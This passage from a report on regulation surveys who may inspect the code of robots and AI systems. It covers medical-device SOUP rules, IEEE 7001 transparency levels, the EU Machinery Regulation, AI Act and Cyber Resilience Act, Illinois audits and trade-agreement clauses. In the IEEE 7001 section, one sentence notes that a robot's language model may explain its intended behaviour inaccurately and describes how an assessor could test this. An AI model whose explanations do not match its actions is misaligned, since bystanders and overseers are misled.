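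Companies have since obtained approval for particular Linux products. Elektrobit, a German maker of car software, received a positive assessment from the testing organisation TÜV Nord for a version in which a separate component supervises Linux. In 2025 Red Hat announced that exida, a certification company, had certified its Linux for cars at the second-lowest of the car industry's four safety levels. Such a certificate covers one product in a stated configuration and comes with a manual of conditions for its use. It does not cover a copy of the same kernel downloaded from the public repository, even though the code is much the same.

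### Software of unknown provenance

Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, components like Linux count as software of unknown provenance (SOUP). A component is SOUP if it is generally available and wasn't developed for a medical device, or if adequate records of its development are missing. Publishing all of its source code doesn't change this, because "provenance" refers to how the software was developed.

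A manufacturer may use SOUP even in a device that could kill a patient. If a failure of the software could injure someone, the manufacturer has to:

- identify the component and its exact version;
- state what the device needs the component to do, and how well;
- state what hardware and other software the component needs;
- consider how its failure could lead to harm, and check its published list of known bugs for any that could.

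If an insulin pump uses an open library to draw its display, the manufacturer must consider what happens if the library freezes, and might add an alarm that doesn't depend on it. Openness helps in practice with the duty to review known bugs, because open projects usually keep their bug lists in public, whereas a closed supplier may publish only part of its list. The manufacturer can also read the library and repair it. But the rule works almost equally well for a closed component, since it concerns what the device does when the component fails.

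### Transparency by levels

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, is based on what different people need to know about an autonomous system. It defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups. The levels are worded so that an assessor can check whether a system reaches them. One group is bystanders, and another is lawyers and expert witnesses. The table covers the other three.

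| Group | What they get as the level rises | Is source code included? |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A description of how the system works, then interactive training, then answers to "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if…?", and finally continuous explanation | No |
| Certifiers | Increasingly detailed evidence about the design and how the developers checked it | Possibly, in confidence |
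| Accident investigators | Records of what the system sensed and did, then of its decisions and the reasons for them | No, the records are what counts |

The standard doesn't require anyone to reach level 5. A buyer or regulator can choose a level for each group and write it into a contract or rule.

An answer to "what would you do if I stepped in front of you?" would be far more useful to the person on the pavement than a link to OM1's repository. But if a language model writes the answer, the robot may act differently. An assessor could test this by asking the robot the question and then moving a dummy in front of it.

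### The Machinery Regulation

Standards are mostly voluntary, though following one can make it easier to show compliance with a law. As of December 2026, the European Union has three laws that directly affect who may inspect the inner workings of a robot or an AI system, and Illinois has one.

| Law | Who gets to look | At what | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | National authorities | Source code or programming logic of safety-related software | January 2027 |
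| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Authorities | Source code, if other checks are not enough | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission | The model, including source code | August 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Authorities, and in one case the public | Technical documentation and list of components | December 2027 |
| Illinois's audit law | An independent auditor | What the annual audit requires | 2028 |

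The Machinery Regulation matters most for robots. It applies from January 2027, according to *New Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (Heuer-James and Schmeling, 2023), and an older directive applies until then. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Union, 2023), a manufacturer must keep a technical file for at least ten years. A national authority can demand the source code or programming logic of the safety-related software if it gives reasons and needs the code to check compliance. Importers must also make sure authorities can get the file. So a European authority could ask for the safety-related part of Unitree's closed motion program.

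The regulation defines source code as "the currently installed version" of the software, in a form that humans can understand. This definition sensibly refers to what is on the machine rather than to a copy in a repository. The authority would still have to check that the source code it receives matches the installed software, something British inspectors of Huawei's equipment couldn't do reliably. The definition probably leaves out weights, since 30 billion unlabelled numbers are not in a form that humans can understand. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the file must instead describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the maker developed and tested it.

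A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easily accessible at all times. It must also collect evidence of changes to its software. These requirements are weaker than remote attestation, but they would at least let an owner compare a robot's software with a published list of releases.

More detailed records are available only to authorities. Makers must enable a log of the safety software's versions going back five years. If a machine has what the regulation calls "self-evolving behaviour", it must also keep data on its safety-related decisions for one year. Such a machine should, where relevant, communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why, similar to what IEEE 7001 offers users.

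Most manufacturers can declare on their own responsibility that a machine complies. But when a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, an approved testing body must be involved. If that body certifies a design, the certificate lasts at most five years, and the manufacturer must report later changes that could affect compliance and get additional approval for them. This handles updates better than a single inspection does. However, the body may release its report only with the manufacturer's agreement, and without it a buyer sees the certificate but not the reasoning behind it.

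These rules may not cover some robots. The regulation excludes many household appliances that other EU laws cover, as well as machines specially built for temporary use in research laboratories. It isn't clear how an authority would classify a humanoid robot that washes dishes.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act sets stricter conditions. Under *Article 74*, authorities may see a high-risk AI system's source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and only after they have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient. They must keep what they learn confidential.

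This power, under Article 74 of the AI Act, no longer applies to most robots. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, and ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* dates the change to 27 July 2026. Only a few articles of the Act still apply to AI in machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a manufacturer should in principle not need a separate assessment under the Act.

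The Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. That seems fair for the requirements, although their exact content hasn't been written yet. The authority may even have better access to code, because the Machinery Regulation doesn't require it to exhaust other tests first, though it can demand only the safety-related software.

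Other high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, stay under the AI Act. Their main requirements apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in other regulated products from 2 August 2028, so authorities have little to check with their right to source code before then. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It has the same right to source code, backed by fines if it makes a formal decision, and can appoint outside experts and auditors. It can't use these powers on AI in machinery. But the language model that a robot uses in the cloud may be a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models and request access to them, including their source code.

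Anyone who publishes an AI system or its components has fewer duties under the Act:

- The Act mostly doesn't apply to AI systems under a free and open-source licence, unless they are high-risk, fall under a prohibition, or have to disclose something to users, as chatbots do.
- Developers of open general-purpose models don't have to prepare the usual technical documentation if they publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. They lose this exemption if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training.
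- Suppliers of other open components don't have to sign an agreement with the maker of a high-risk system about information and technical access.

These exemptions protect volunteers from paperwork they couldn't handle, and publishing a component does make some paperwork unnecessary. But a robot maker that builds on an open-weight model may receive less documentation than one that builds on a closed model, and access to the weights doesn't replace the missing documentation.

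### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of nearly all products that contain software and connect to a network or another device. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This duty doesn't apply to a flaw that only a researcher has demonstrated, as Laflamme did with the G1.

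The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and must normally provide security updates for at least five years. They must also keep a list of the software components in each product, which would help a company find 70 copies of OpenSSL in a base station. Authorities can demand the list, but manufacturers don't have to publish it.

Volunteers who give code away non-commercially have no duties under the Act. The Act creates a lighter category, the open-source steward, for organisations such as foundations that support open software intended for commercial use. A steward needs a written security policy, must cooperate with authorities and must report exploited flaws in so far as it helps develop the software, but authorities can't fine it. OpenMind would hardly qualify as a steward for the robots it sells, because selling them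 in the EU under its own name would make it a manufacturer, however much of the code it published.

A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open component must report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. This rule somewhat helps a project like OpenSSL before 2014, but it doesn't fund code review.

The Act rewards publication directly in one case. Makers of certain important products, such as operating systems and routers, often need an outside assessment, but they can assess an open-source product themselves if its technical documentation is public when it goes on sale. The public then gets the design documents and risk assessment as well as the code, which is far more than most open projects offer, and lawmakers are counting on someone outside to read them.

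### Audits and public records in the United States

Illinois law requires large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Developers can't opt out of it, whereas they could withdraw the voluntary access that some now promise evaluators. The law would affect a robot maker like OpenMind only indirectly, through the companies whose models it uses. How much an audit can find will depend heavily on whether the auditors examine weights and training records or mainly the developer's own documents.

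Few laws give the public the code itself. In October 2017, the month in which the judge released the code of New York City's DNA program, the city council considered a bill that would have required agencies to publish the source code of the algorithms they use. Critics warned that this would expose the city's systems to attack, and the council set up a task force instead, as Katyal recounts in *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy* (2019). Katyal blames intellectual property law for much of the secrecy, because patent and copyright protection for software has changed so often that companies are safest treating their code as a trade secret.

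Freedom of information laws occasionally help people obtain government software. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* mentions that campaigners obtained a computer model behind US policy on greenhouse gases from the Environmental Protection Agency. But the federal law covers only records that an agency controls, and a company that licenses software to the government often keeps control of the source code. An agency that rented robots from a private company might have no code to hand over. The law also exempts trade secrets.

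### Trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit governments' power to demand disclosure of source code and algorithms. The Knight Institute writes that technology companies successfully fought for these provisions.

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, strictly limits when the three governments may demand source code. They may not demand the code of software owned by a company from another member country, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software or a product that contains it. A regulator or court may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or legal case, as long as it protects the code against unauthorised disclosure.

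The clause in the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom also forbids demands for source code, but makes exceptions for certification procedures, courts and competition authorities.

These exceptions fit the Machinery Regulation fairly well, since an authority there asks for particular code, gives reasons and doesn't publish it. A rule requiring every robot maker to publish its source code before selling any robots would be much harder to defend. Canada, for example, would probably need another exception in the agreement to impose such a rule on an American company like OpenMind. Unitree couldn't rely on the same clause, because China isn't a member.
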